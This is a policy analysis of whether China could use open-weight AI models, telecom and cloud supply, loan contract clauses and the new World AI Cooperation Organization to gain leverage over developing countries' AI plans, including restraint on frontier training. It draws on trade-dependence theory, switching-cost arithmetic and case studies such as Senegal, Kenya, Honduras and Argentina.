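The model is a set of files. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fills one terabyte, which a ministry with a good connection could download in a few hours. Running it takes chips with enough memory to hold all the parameters at once. Eight 950DTs have 1,152 gigabytes between them, just enough for one copy. If the 600 inference chips in Huawei's Egyptian bid were 950DTs, they could run at most 75 copies, which could serve several ministries but not a whole country.

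Once the files are on the ministry's own servers, the model works without DeepSeek's help. DeepSeek does not see the ministry's questions and has no password it could withdraw. It could refuse technical support or change the licence for later versions, but it could not delete the copy or stop it from working. But DeepSeek can close accounts on the app and online service it runs itself, just as a cloud company can.

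Open-weight models suit what Beijing seems to want from AI. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at nearly everything. Chan also said they are developing every layer of the technology, from chips to applications. A free model helps people abroad get used to Chinese AI, and some may later pay for Chinese cloud services to run it.

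Foreign use of Chinese models could also help Huawei. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and to train new ones. Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, thinks this could move the centre of AI development from the United States to China. For now, though, foreign users of DeepSeek's models can run them on Nvidia's chips, and most will have to while Huawei has so few chips to spare. Changing chips is also harder than changing models because of software lock-in.

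A published model gives China almost no leverage to secure restraint. Egypt can already download the model, and China cannot take it back if Egypt breaks a promise. China could bargain only with models that it had not yet released. If Alibaba stopped publishing new versions of Qwen and offered them only to governments that had agreed not to train frontier AI, it would have to keep the parameters on its own servers, because a single leaked copy would end its control. Alibaba would also lose many of the users that free models attract, and governments could turn to any other company that still published its models.

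Free models give a government less reason to train its own. A health ministry that can download a good model and adapt it to local languages may see no point in spending years and billions of dollars on an inferior one. This would be true whether or not China asked for anything.

They also make a promise of restraint harder to write. Adapting a downloaded model usually takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. A government that promised never to perform a training run of 10²⁶ operations could keep its promise and still download a model that a Chinese company had already trained, then retrain it to break into computer networks.

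## How dependence on a supplier forms and what it allows

Chinese suppliers can withhold goods and services such as spare parts, software updates, repairs and access to a cloud account, but they cannot take back a downloaded model. How much pressure withholding them puts on a government depends on how hard it would be to buy from someone else.

### What makes a supplier hard to replace

When a Huawei radio on a mast breaks, the phone company usually has to replace it with another Huawei radio, because the radio has to work with a processing unit at the same site and equipment makers have traditionally designed the connection between the two for their own products. A phone company that wants to change suppliers therefore has to do so district by district rather than part by part. It can stockpile radios in case Huawei stops selling to it, but it would still depend on Huawei for future security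 updates.

The phone company's staff use Huawei's management software to find faults and change settings on thousands of base stations. Nokia's software can't fully control Huawei's equipment, so during a switch to Nokia the company has to run both systems and employ people who understand each.

Data is often easier to move than the programs that use it. If the 1.6 petabytes of storage at Kenya's Konza data centre were full, copying everything would take about five months over a one-gigabit connection, or 15 days over a ten-gigabit one. At five cents a gigabyte, a commercial cloud company would charge about $80,000 to transfer the data out. But if a tax office had built its payment system around a database that only Alibaba offers, its programmers would have to rewrite the system for the new cloud, test it, and keep the old one running until the new one worked.

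Staff training also makes it harder to switch suppliers. If each of the 200 engineers in Alibaba's training programme for Senegal later needed three months to learn a competitor's system, Senegal would lose 50 person-years of work. The engineers may also prefer the system they know, because their qualifications are worth less without it, and a minister is likely to ask them what to buy.

AI chips come with their own software. Most AI developers use CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and Huawei's equivalent is CANN. Developers usually describe a model in a general framework such as PyTorch, which can run on either company's chips, so simple programs need few changes to move from one to the other. But teams that train large models write some of their code directly for the chip to make it run faster, and they would have to rewrite and retest that code to switch chips.

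The difficulty of moving code between chips mostly protects Nvidia for now, because far more code exists for its CUDA software than for Huawei's equivalent, CANN. If Egypt bought Huawei's chips, its developers would have to adapt their code to CANN, and after several years, switching back would take a similar amount of work. A government that trained its own models would find switching hardest. A ministry that only ran a finished model would hardly notice the change, since some popular open-weight models already run on both.

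### When a customer switches

The switching cost is what a customer must spend, or lose in service, to replace one supplier with another. A customer stays while the rival's yearly advantage, added up over the life of the equipment, is smaller than the switching cost. With later savings discounted in the same way as loan repayments, the customer switches only if

yearly advantage × [1 − (1 + r)⁻ᵀ] ÷ r > switching cost,

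where r is the discount rate and T is the life of the new equipment in years. At 8 percent over ten years, saving $1 million a year is worth $6.7 million today.

An American programme gives an idea of what it costs to switch suppliers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, pays smaller carriers to remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE. Its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) puts the approved cost estimates at $4.98 billion. The programme has 126 applications from carriers with two million customers or fewer, so the average is at most about $40 million per application.

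That $40 million includes new equipment, which a carrier would have had to buy eventually anyway. Suppose the new equipment costs $30 million, and removing the old equipment, moving customers over and retraining staff costs $10 million. If the carrier switches just after installing a Huawei network, it throws away equipment with its whole life ahead of it. If it waits until the equipment wears out, it loses only the $10 million. Assuming that Huawei's equipment also cost $30 million and loses value evenly over ten years, the rule gives:

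| When the carrier switches | Value of old equipment thrown away | Switching cost | Yearly advantage the rival must offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after installing it | $30 million | $40 million | $6.0 million |
| Halfway through its life | $15 million | $25 million | $3.7 million |
| When it wears out | $0 | $10 million | $1.5 million |

Most carriers would wait until the equipment wore out, because by then a rival needs to offer only a quarter as much.

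Huawei often keeps customers at that point too, but lock-in is only part of the reason. If Huawei bid 30 percent below the rival's $30 million, the carrier would pay $9 million more for the rival's equipment, on top of the $10 million switching cost. To make up for this, the rival's equipment would have to be worth about $2.8 million a year more in other ways, such as reliability. Nearly half of that amount comes from Huawei's lower price, which would attract a new customer just as much. A government may therefore buy from Huawei again simply because it is still the cheapest supplier.

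Switching also takes a long time. Congress created the American programme under a 2019 law, but by June 2026 carriers had finished the work for only 53 of the 126 applications. Much of the delay came from Congress, which at first provided $1.9 billion and did not authorise the rest until December 2024. In the latest progress reports, about 35 percent of carriers also reported trouble getting replacement equipment, 15 percent a shortage of workers, 15 percent weather delays and 11 percent waits for permits or access to sites. In May the FCC gave 26 companies more time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026).

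The American government was able to borrow the missing $3.08 billion, and it repaid the money after an auction of radio frequencies raised $3.57 billion, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026) reports. Few African governments could raise such a sum to replace equipment that already works. The Cairo Review attributes Africa's dependence on China to this shortage of money rather than to anything special about Chinese technology. A government that took a Chinese loan because it lacked money can find itself unable to pay for replacing what the loan bought.

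### How unequal dependence becomes power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that this kind of dependence gives a country political influence over a trading partner when it can interrupt their trade and the partner would suffer much more from the interruption. His main example was Nazi Germany, which bought so much from the countries of southeastern Europe that they could not easily find other customers. The economist Barry Eichengreen notes that other economists ignored the book for years, but that this "influence effect" is now central to the study of how states use trade for power.

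Senegal's relationship with Huawei is an example of one-sided dependence. The $83 million Chinese loan for the third phase of Senegal's government network equals less than 0.2 percent of what Huawei earned abroad in 2024. Losing Senegal's business would have little effect on the company, while Senegal would need a new supplier for a network that connects its ministries.

The supplier's power is limited because a customer can pay to switch. If Huawei threatened to stop supporting the American-sized carrier halfway through its equipment's life, the carrier could switch for $25 million plus the cost of any disruption, and it would refuse any demand that would cost more than that. The disruption could cost more than the switch itself if the supplier cut off service before the customer could replace it, as would happen with a cloud account.

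The economists David Yang of Harvard and Ernest Liu of Princeton have tested Hirschman's predictions with modern trade data. According to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), they found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. They measured the power to disrupt trade, so their result is better evidence of China's weight as a trading partner than of its control of networks. A government might give in to Beijing because it fears losing Chinese customers for its copper, even if it could replace its Chinese data centre next year.

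Hirschman later criticised his own theory in his 1978 essay *Beyond asymmetry*. He argued that the weaker country also has an advantage, because it thinks about the relationship much more than the stronger one, which has many other partners to attend to. A small country that resents its dependence can therefore work steadily at reducing it. Kenya may be doing some of this by bringing Amazon into Konza.

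### Where China controls a network and where it only sells equipment

Hirschman studied pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, study whole networks. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, and the ties between them. New nodes tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most ties, because those give them access to more of the network. A few nodes therefore become hubs that the rest can hardly avoid, and no single bank or phone company can change this by leaving.

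A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage over others in the network.

Besides owning the hub, a state needs laws and institutions that let it give orders to the companies that run the hub. Farrell and Newman compare two American cases. The US government and its allies could monitor and block payments that relied on SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international transfers. On the internet, the US government could collect information from American companies, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut off whole countries.

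China's position is almost the reverse. Its companies have little legal protection against orders from Beijing, but they run few hubs. Huawei may supply base stations in Kenya and Zambia, but a call between the two countries doesn't have to pass through a Huawei hub. Each phone company runs its own network and could replace its equipment without the others' agreement. Huawei has many separate customers who depend on it, as in Hirschman's theory, but they do not form one network that China controls. A shared remote support centre would be closer to a hub if Huawei's engineers used it to log in to many countries' networks.

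Cables give China less leverage than mobile networks do. China's HMN Tech has built only 7 percent of today's undersea cable, whereas Britain had a near monopoly on the world's communications infrastructure before the First World War. HMN Tech also usually hands the cables it builds over to their owners. Even where a Chinese company owns the cable, other cables serve many of the same coasts.

Chinese cloud providers are more like hubs, but in most large markets outside China their customers could switch to an American competitor. In AI, Nvidia is the supplier that is hard to avoid, and the US government controls whom it may sell to.

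Spying doesn't require a hub. Chilukuri and Scanlon report that African Union staff discovered in 2018 that the organisation's headquarters, which Chinese companies had built and equipped, had been sending data to Shanghai every night for more than five years. China and the African Union's leaders denied the story. If it is true, China gained a great deal of information from one building, but secretly gathering information does not give Beijing a service it can threaten to withdraw.

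The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected new hubs to appear in networks over time and dependence to become more mutual. Farrell and Newman reply that the networks they studied became more centralised. Digital infrastructure in developing countries so far looks more like what Keohane and Nye expected, at least for cables and cloud services, because governments can often choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

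### Whether China would cut off a customer

A threat to cut off a customer works only if the customer believes it. Huawei earned nearly $50 billion abroad in 2024, which helped fund the roughly $25 billion it spent on research and development. Cutting off a customer that spent $50 million a year would cost it about 0.1 percent of its foreign revenue. But every other customer would hear about it, and if they moved 1 percent of their purchases to other suppliers, Huawei would lose about $500 million more a year, ten times the revenue lost from the first customer.

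The switching rule suggests that carriers might leave a supplier they feared would cut them off. A carrier that could buy from Huawei at 30 percent less would stay unless the rival was better by $2.8 million a year. If the carrier came to believe that each year brought a 5 percent chance of a cut-off costing it $60 million, its expected loss would be $3 million a year. That would exceed the $2.8 million threshold, so the carrier would switch when its equipment wore out. American officials have warned governments about this risk for years, and a cut-off by Huawei would confirm their warnings.

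Huawei would bear most of the cost of carrying out the threat, while Beijing would get whatever the threatened government conceded. Beijing could order the company to go ahead or compensate it, but it would still be damaging an exporter it has spent decades supporting. The threat is therefore most believable when Beijing cares a great deal about the demand, as it does with demands over Taiwan. A threat over another country's AI policy is harder to believe, because Beijing has never treated that as a comparable interest.

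Gorsky notes that US intelligence agencies named China's ability to disrupt foreign telecommunications as a tool of coercion in their 2025 threat assessment. He adds that many African online government services and security communications depend on Chinese systems. Neither point is an example of China coercing a government this way. A private threat could stay out of the public record, since a government that gave in would have little reason to talk about it.

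Recent reports of Chinese pressure in Africa mostly involve methods that don't require control over a network. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that China extended tariff-free trade to every African country except Eswatini, which recognises Taiwan. It also reports that Zambia abruptly postponed RightsCon, a large conference on digital rights, in April 2026. The organisers said Zambian officials told them that Chinese diplomats had objected to Taiwanese participants, though the Lowy Institute treats the Chinese role as an allegation.

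The United States caused a well-documented cut-off in 2026. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI company, that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

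The order shows that a government will sometimes accept commercial damage when it thinks its security is at stake. It does not prove that threats to cut off access work, because Washington did not issue it to extract a concession from a particular customer. The response also fits the switching rule. Woodward and Rogoyski advise other countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers, and keep open-weight models in reserve. Chinese companies now lead in releasing such models, so an American cut-off gives governments a reason to use Chinese technology. A Chinese cut-off would likewise give them a reason to move away from it.

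### How much recipients decide for themselves

Garcia and Marino (2026) argue in *China and African Sovereignty*, published in The Diplomat, that talk of lock-in treats African governments as if they had no say. Both teach at the US Army War College, and they accept that China's presence is large. Huawei has signed more than 70 cloud and online-government deals with governments or state-owned companies in 41 countries, and sub-Saharan Africa accounts for 36 percent of the deals, more than any other region. But Garcia and Marino argue that the number of contracts does not measure China's influence, because African governments write their own rules and bargain with several suppliers.

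Garcia and Marino's best evidence is in data law. Kenya, Rwanda and Zambia require companies, American and Chinese alike, to keep certain data inside the country. Kenya based its law largely on the European Union's data protection regulation. Nigeria's legislature has advanced a bill that would require foreign AI systems to be registered and approved before use there. Garcia and Marino admit that governments facing civil war or insurgency have much less power to set terms, and they see the most independence in Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Rwanda.

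These laws show that buying from Huawei does not oblige a government to adopt Chinese rules, but they are weaker evidence against technical dependence. A law can require Kenyan data to stay in Kenya, but it can't make Huawei's equipment work with Nokia's or force Alibaba to release the next version of its software. Such a law may even increase dependence by creating demand for local data centres that Chinese companies are ready to build. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (Jani, 2026), based on research in Kenya, also finds that pursuing digital sovereignty can make a country more dependent.

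Companies now sell "sovereign" clouds and AI data centres, which Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* to the oil concessions of the 20th century. Those concessions gave foreign companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East, and host governments lost much of their control over it. They admit the comparison is imperfect, because the oil was already in the ground while AI companies bring the technology with them. They recommend measuring how much technology a supplier actually transfers. Senegal could do this by checking whether its 200 trained engineers could keep the national cloud running for a year without Alibaba's help.

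Both sides of this debate can be right, because a government's freedom changes over time. It has the most before it signs a contract and when its equipment wears out, and the least just after installation. It also has more freedom if its ministries and phone companies buy from several suppliers, because no single supplier can then disrupt everything at once. In November, *US-China battle for African connectivity comes to Cape Town* (Schutters, 2026) reported new American money for African networks, which could widen the choice of suppliers. But a rival's promise adds little freedom until the rival delivers. *China's Digital Silk Road tightens grip on Africa* (Akwagyiram, 2026) gives the example of Kenya's cancelled $1 billion project with Microsoft and G42.

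Governments may also want what China offers. In a 2021 article, the legal scholars Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz called this the "Beijing Effect", after the "Brussels Effect", the spread of European Union rules to other countries. They argued that China influences how other countries govern data partly because its companies build the infrastructure, and partly because governments that want digital development and more control over data see China as an example. Hu (2026), in *What Critics Get Wrong About China's Digital Silk Road*, likewise argues that the initiative thrives largely because governments find it an attractive alternative.

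Kenya adopted a European-style law even though Huawei has built a great deal there, so the Beijing Effect is not automatic. Where it does occur, China gains influence without threatening anyone, but it can't control which parts of its example others follow. A government that admires China's approach to AI might copy its emphasis on practical uses or its effort to build every layer of the technology at home.

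## What China asks of partner governments and whether they comply

China's state banks write political clauses into many of their loan contracts, although the government says it lends without political conditions. Beijing also insists that its diplomatic partners not recognise Taiwan, and it seeks their support at the United Nations. Governments' responses give some idea of what they might do about AI in return for Chinese money.

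### Political clauses in loan contracts

Chinese lenders and their borrowers rarely publish their contracts. *How China Lends* (Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, 2021) analysed 100 that AidData had found in official registers, gazettes and parliamentary websites. Chinese state lenders had signed them with 24 governments between 2000 and 2020, for a total of $36.6 billion. The paper compared them with 142 loan contracts between Cameroon and 28 other lenders, because Cameroon was the only developing country that had published all its contracts for foreign project loans.

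The 100 contracts are a small sample of the more than 2,000 loan agreements that Chinese state lenders have signed with developing countries this century. But each lender uses a few standard templates with all its borrowers, so a clause that appears in many of the 100 probably appears in many of the others.

Every contract signed after 2014 contains or refers to a confidentiality clause. Most of these clauses forbid the borrower to reveal the terms unless the law requires it. Only 2 of the 142 loans to Cameroon had anything comparable. A Chinese loan contract could therefore contain a promise about AI without the public knowing, so the lack of known examples is weaker evidence that none exist than it would be for a lender that published its terms. But a secret promise would be of limited use, because it could not reassure other countries deciding whether to hold back themselves.

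A loan contract lists events of default, such as a missed payment, that allow the lender to demand the whole remaining debt immediately. Almost all the Chinese contracts have a cross-default clause, under which a default on another lender's loan counts as a default on the Chinese loan. Commercial banks use the same clause because a bank that waits while other lenders collect may find nothing left.

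The China Development Bank's contracts also include default triggers unrelated to repayment. All those in the sample treat the end of diplomatic relations with China as a default, and about half also protect Chinese companies. Under a 2010 contract with Ecuador, the bank could call in its loan if any Ecuadorian public body seized a Chinese entity's property, stopped it from doing business, or put it at a disadvantage through a measure that did not apply generally. If Ecuador had banned Huawei by name from its mobile networks, the bank might have been able to demand repayment of a loan unrelated to telecommunications. A security rule for all suppliers would probably not have triggered the clause.

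These findings rest on only seven or eight China Development Bank contracts. The clause about diplomatic relations is not unique to China, since two loans to Cameroon from India's export-import bank have a similar one.

China Exim, which signed most of the contracts, uses vaguer wording. In 77 percent of its loans, it can stop payment and demand its money back if a change of law or government policy in either country makes the agreement impossible to carry out. Four out of five of its non-concessional loans also let the bank cancel the loan if it decides that keeping it would be "contrary to any directive of any agency". A Chinese ministry could issue such a directive, so Beijing could use one of these loans to put pressure on a government over AI even if the contract never mentioned AI.

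Clauses like these give a lender some power after construction ends. Until the borrower has repaid the loan, China Exim can threaten to call it in, even though it can no longer withhold money for the finished network. A treasury that borrowed $100 million for a national network and data centre on the terms described earlier would still owe $66.7 million after ten years. It would normally pay about $8 million the following year, but if China Exim called in the loan, it would have to repay the whole $66.7 million.

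A treasury that could borrow the money elsewhere would lose only the loan's remaining subsidy, about $9 million if it borrowed at 5 percent and $19 million at 9 percent. A treasury that could not borrow at all would default, and its other lenders could then invoke their own cross-default clauses. So the threat is most serious for governments in financial distress, which are least likely to be able to afford frontier AI.

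Gelpern and colleagues did not systematically study how lenders use these clauses, but they describe one case. The China Development Bank had lent Argentina $2 billion for a railway, under a contract that let the bank cancel the loan if Argentina cancelled a $4.7 billion Chinese loan for two dams in Patagonia. When a new government tried to stop the dams on environmental grounds, the bank threatened to cancel the railway loan, and the government quickly backed down.

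Argentina changed a domestic policy because it wanted the railway, so a Chinese lender might be able to tie a promise about AI to a project that a government wanted more than the AI. But the bank had a clear commercial reason to carry out its threat in Argentina, because it was protecting Chinese money and construction contracts. It would not have that reason in a dispute over another country's AI policy.

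Lenders do not always use the powers they have. Russia held Ukrainian bonds that it could have called in over Ukraine's unpaid gas bills, but it waited until Ukraine stopped paying on the bonds themselves. Georgetown law professor Anna Gelpern told the international development news site Devex that the Chinese contracts contain no "smoking gun clause". She thinks their power comes from the combination of clauses.

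The study mentions no clause that requires a borrower to limit a technology. Its closest example of a loan tied to a lasting domestic policy is the World Bank's financing for an oil pipeline from Chad to Cameroon. In return, Chad agreed to route its oil revenue through an account in London and to let a public oversight board approve withdrawals. The money began to flow in 2004. By 2006 Chad had changed its law, and the World Bank froze the account and suspended most of its payments to the country. The two sides settled within the year, but a later review found that the arrangement was fragile and ultimately ineffective. Chad already had its pipeline when it changed the law, much as a government would already have its computers once a data centre was finished.

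### Collateral held in China

A lender that holds a borrower's cash can recover a debt without winning in court. Ecuador's state oil company sold oil to PetroChina, which paid into an account at the China Development Bank. The bank could deduct from that account what Ecuador's finance ministry owed on a $1 billion loan.

*How China Collateralizes* (Gelpern, Haddad and colleagues, 2025) found that collateral effectively secured almost half of China's lending to governments and government-backed borrowers in emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2021. The secured loans came to $420 billion across 57 countries. The share is lower than the 72 percent AidData reported in 2023, at least partly because it includes the early years of the period, when secured loans were rarer.

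Chinese lenders rarely take the project as collateral, preferring cash in Chinese bank accounts. A borrower that fell behind on a data-centre loan would therefore be more likely to lose oil revenue than the data centre. More than 60 percent of the secured loans are backed by revenue from commodities unrelated to the project, such as copper or cocoa, according to *How China Collateralizes*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre. Around half share their collateral with other loans, in arrangements that can last 15 to 20 years.

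AidData's *Out of public sight, China's state-backed lenders secure priority repayment* reports that in low-income commodity exporters, the balances average more than 20 percent of the government's annual payments to all its foreign creditors. A government that lost access to that money could soon have trouble paying its other lenders.

The collateral mainly secures repayment, though. As long as the borrower pays on time and triggers no other clause, the lender has no obvious right to keep the cash. Collateral also gives Beijing little hold over the countries best placed to build large AI sites. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates export a lot of oil but can pay for data centres without pledging it to a Chinese bank.

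### Recognising Beijing instead of Taiwan

Beijing regards Taiwan, a self-governing island, as part of China and refuses diplomatic relations with any government that recognises it. A government can meet this condition in a day, and everyone can see whether it has.

Honduras switched diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China in March 2023. Joseph Wu, then Taiwan's foreign minister, said Honduras had first asked Taiwan for about $2.45 billion for a hospital, a dam and debt relief. The Honduran foreign minister, Eduardo Enrique Reina, replied that Honduras had proposed refinancing its debt and had not asked for a gift. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, switched in January 2024. It had reportedly asked Taiwan for about $83 million to replace income it was losing from an Australian-funded centre for asylum seekers.

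The governments reportedly asked Taiwan for both sums, but Taiwan had an interest in making the switches look like purchases. What China paid is unknown, because the communiqués announcing the new relations with Beijing do not mention money. A government that would otherwise borrow at 5 percent would gain about $11 million from the $100 million network loan after a 20 percent overcharge. If the reported request is accurate, Nauru wanted almost eight times that, so a single cheap loan might not be enough to buy even a small country's recognition.

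Beijing does withhold some benefits from governments that refuse to drop their recognition of Taiwan, as Eswatini's exclusion from China's tariff-free trade shows. Yet Gelpern, Horn and colleagues' sample of contracts, which ends in 2020, includes one between a Chinese state lender and the Honduran government, which still recognised Taiwan at the time. Beijing seems to apply the condition more strictly to favours than to ordinary commercial lending.

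Recognition can also be temporary. Nauru had already switched from Taiwan to China in 2002 and back in 2005. Honduras may be reconsidering its ties with China. Nasry Asfura, its president since January 2026, campaigned on restoring relations with Taiwan. In June 2026, *Taiwán revela conversaciones con Honduras para restablecer relaciones diplomáticas* (Lagos, 2026) reported that Taiwan had confirmed talks with Honduras about renewing relations, cooperation projects and trade. Three days later, Honduras denied that any talks were taking place, and the Chinese embassy backed the denial, according to *Embajada de China respalda a Honduras por descartar vínculos con Taiwán* (La Prensa, 2026).

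In September Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, met a Honduran congressman and said that Taiwan was open to all possibilities, according to Focus Taiwan's *Honduran lawmaker visits Taiwan, meets with FM amid severed ties* (2026). Honduras had still not restored relations with Taiwan. Beijing may have bought recognition from one Honduran government and then had to persuade the next to maintain it. A new government could also abandon its predecessor's promise about AI, and that breach would be harder to detect because a training run is easier to hide than the opening of an embassy.

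### Votes at the United Nations

Few governments still recognise Taiwan, so we can learn little about most of China's partners from the countries that switched recognition to Beijing. Researchers have therefore looked for Chinese influence in the UN General Assembly, where almost every government votes on dozens of resolutions a year.

Flores-Macías and Kreps (2013), in *The Foreign Policy Consequences of Trade*, found that the more African and Latin American countries traded with China between 1992 and 2006, the more closely their foreign policy matched China's. They used several statistical methods, including some intended to separate the effect of trade on policy from the effect of policy on trade. Their study predates the Belt and Road Initiative and covers trade, not loans or infrastructure.

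In *Apples and Dragon Fruits*, Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) studied the reverse question of which African governments China chooses to finance. They found that foreign policy helped explain who received aid on generous terms, while commercial interests better explained China's less generous loans. In an early version, they estimated that African governments that voted with China 10 percent more often received 86 percent more aid on average.

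That estimate measures how a country's votes affect the money it receives, so it does not show that aid changed anyone's vote. But if officials know that China rewards governments that support it, some may vote with China in the hope of a future loan. The reward would then work as an inducement even without a written condition.

Raess, Ren and Wagner (2022), in *Hidden Strings Attached?*, looked at both aid and more commercial state finance. They found signs that Chinese money draws recipients closer to China at the UN, which would fit an unwritten condition. None of the three studies isolates digital projects, so they cannot show whether a data centre wins more support than a road of the same price.

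It is hard to rule out that governments already friendly to China simply receive more money. Suppose ten friendly governments vote with China 80 percent of the time and receive $100 million each, while ten others vote with it 60 percent of the time and receive $20 million each. In a simple comparison, the extra $80 million would appear to have bought 20 percentage points of agreement, even if every government would have voted the same way without it.

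Researchers can reduce this problem by following each country over time. If Senegal has always been friendly to China, its friendliness cannot explain why it votes with China more often after a new loan than before. But if a new Senegalese president wants closer relations with China, Senegal's loans from China and its votes with China may both increase without either causing the other.

Another approach is to find something that changes how much China lends but has no direct effect on how the borrower votes. In a 2021 study of whether Chinese aid raises economic growth, Dreher and colleagues used China's production of steel and other materials. When China produces more of them, it tends to finance more construction abroad, particularly in countries that often receive its money. Senegal's votes do not affect Chinese steel output, so lending that rises with steel output is less likely to be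 a reward for votes. However, a Chinese steel boom also means larger purchases of iron ore, which could influence an ore exporter's votes even without a loan.

Governments also risk very little by voting with China at the UN. General Assembly resolutions are generally not binding, and few citizens notice them. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council rejected a proposal to debate China's treatment of Muslims in Xinjiang by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. Indonesia, Senegal and the United Arab Emirates voted with China, while Brazil and Malaysia abstained. If two of the 19 had changed sides, the debate would have gone ahead. The support of those governments therefore mattered a lot to Beijing, though it carried almost no political risk for them at home.

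Recognising Beijing is a bigger concession, because the government loses Taiwan's aid and perhaps access to its market. Changing a domestic policy can be a bigger concession still. Argentina's government wanted to stop two dams, and accepted them only after a threat to a $2 billion loan.

There is much less evidence that Chinese finance stops governments from doing things that bring them large benefits. Kenya still owes China Exim for the Konza data centre, yet it has brought Amazon's equipment to the site. Beijing may never have asked Kenya to keep Amazon out, but the case suggests that a Chinese loan does not by itself make a government give up a useful technology.

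### What China asks on AI

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road forum in October 2023. It says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development, and condemns using technological monopolies and unilateral measures to disrupt the supply of AI technology. These passages are clearly aimed at American export controls.

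The initiative also calls for keeping AI under human control and testing systems according to their level of risk, so Beijing accepts that AI needs some rules. But the initiative sets no limit on training, and it does not suggest that poorer countries should leave the most powerful models to others.

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping developing countries build their capacity in AI. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and it passed without a vote. A year later China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, in which it called for more data centres and other digital infrastructure, and for helping developing countries use AI. In both documents China encourages partners to do more with AI.

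China's current five-year plan similarly calls for Belt and Road cooperation on AI. In May 2026 the National Data Administration, which oversees China's data policy, stressed international cooperation in the digital economy in its list of tasks for the year, according to Xinhua.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Beijing's most ambitious diplomatic project on AI is the World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. China proposed it on July 26, 2025, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters.

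Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos and Indonesia among the signatories. Brazil, South Africa and Kenya also signed. Two weeks later Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam joined them, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members.

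According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, the agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI and commits it to developing AI for everyone's benefit, expanding international cooperation, narrowing the gap between countries in access to AI, and addressing the risks together. WAICO will match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, help members build their capacity, coordinate their rules and technical standards, and encourage open-source development.

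The matching service could help Chinese companies find customers. If Kenya's government asked WAICO for help with a medical model, a Chinese company could offer the model, the cloud service to run it and training for local engineers. Common technical standards might make it easier to sell the same package to other governments. None of this would require Kenya to stay away from frontier AI.

WAICO's promoters present its lack of limits as a reason to join. According to a Xinhua report from July 2026, membership will not bring "unnecessary" restrictions on a country's AI development, and members will remain free to work with others. The word "unnecessary" allows for some safety rules, but a government that joined after hearing this assurance would have good reason to object if China later asked it to give up training powerful models.

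WAICO could in theory become a place to negotiate restraint, because one of its purposes is to reduce the risks of AI. Magliveras thinks it might issue legally binding principles without a new treaty. All members sit on its Council, which will try to decide by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, and at least two-thirds of all members must attend.

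Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision in an organisation of 29 members. The figure should be 14 if everyone present votes, because the smallest valid meeting would have 20 members and two-thirds of 20 is just over 13. With 38 members, the smallest valid meeting would have 26, and a proposal would need 18 votes. China could not impose a limit on training by itself, and governments with AI ambitions would have little reason to vote for one.

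Members can also leave with a year's notice. Huawei offered to build Egypt's AI data centres in 12 months, so a government could give notice, start building, and be free of WAICO's rules by the time it turned on the chips. A site large enough for frontier training would probably take longer, but a government could do much of the work before leaving.

WAICO was still being set up in late 2026. China became the first country to ratify the agreement when its legislature approved it on November 6. The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. Magliveras warns that WAICO could therefore start with very few members, because nobody knows when the other signatories will ratify. Members will pay annual contributions, and WAICO can also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves.

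Fewer governments have supported China's AI diplomacy as China has asked more of them. More than 140 co-sponsored the UN resolution, which committed them to nothing. By early November 2026, 38 had signed up to WAICO, which will charge annual dues, and only China had ratified the agreement. The comparison is a little unfair, because countries often take years to ratify a treaty and this one was less than four months old. But it suggests that many governments that support China at the UN are in no hurry to take on even modest obligations.

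None of these documents includes a request for a partner government to refrain from training frontier AI. Beijing could have made such a request in private, but that would have been awkward because it tells developing countries they have an equal right to build AI. A voluntary deal might be easier to defend, since in the 2023 initiative Beijing objects to obstructing other countries, not to countries agreeing on limits. The deal would probably be easier still to defend if Beijing accepted the same limits.

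China has accepted a limit on AI before. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries accepted this limit without being offered cables or data centres in return, but it covered only one military use of AI, not how powerful a model either could train.

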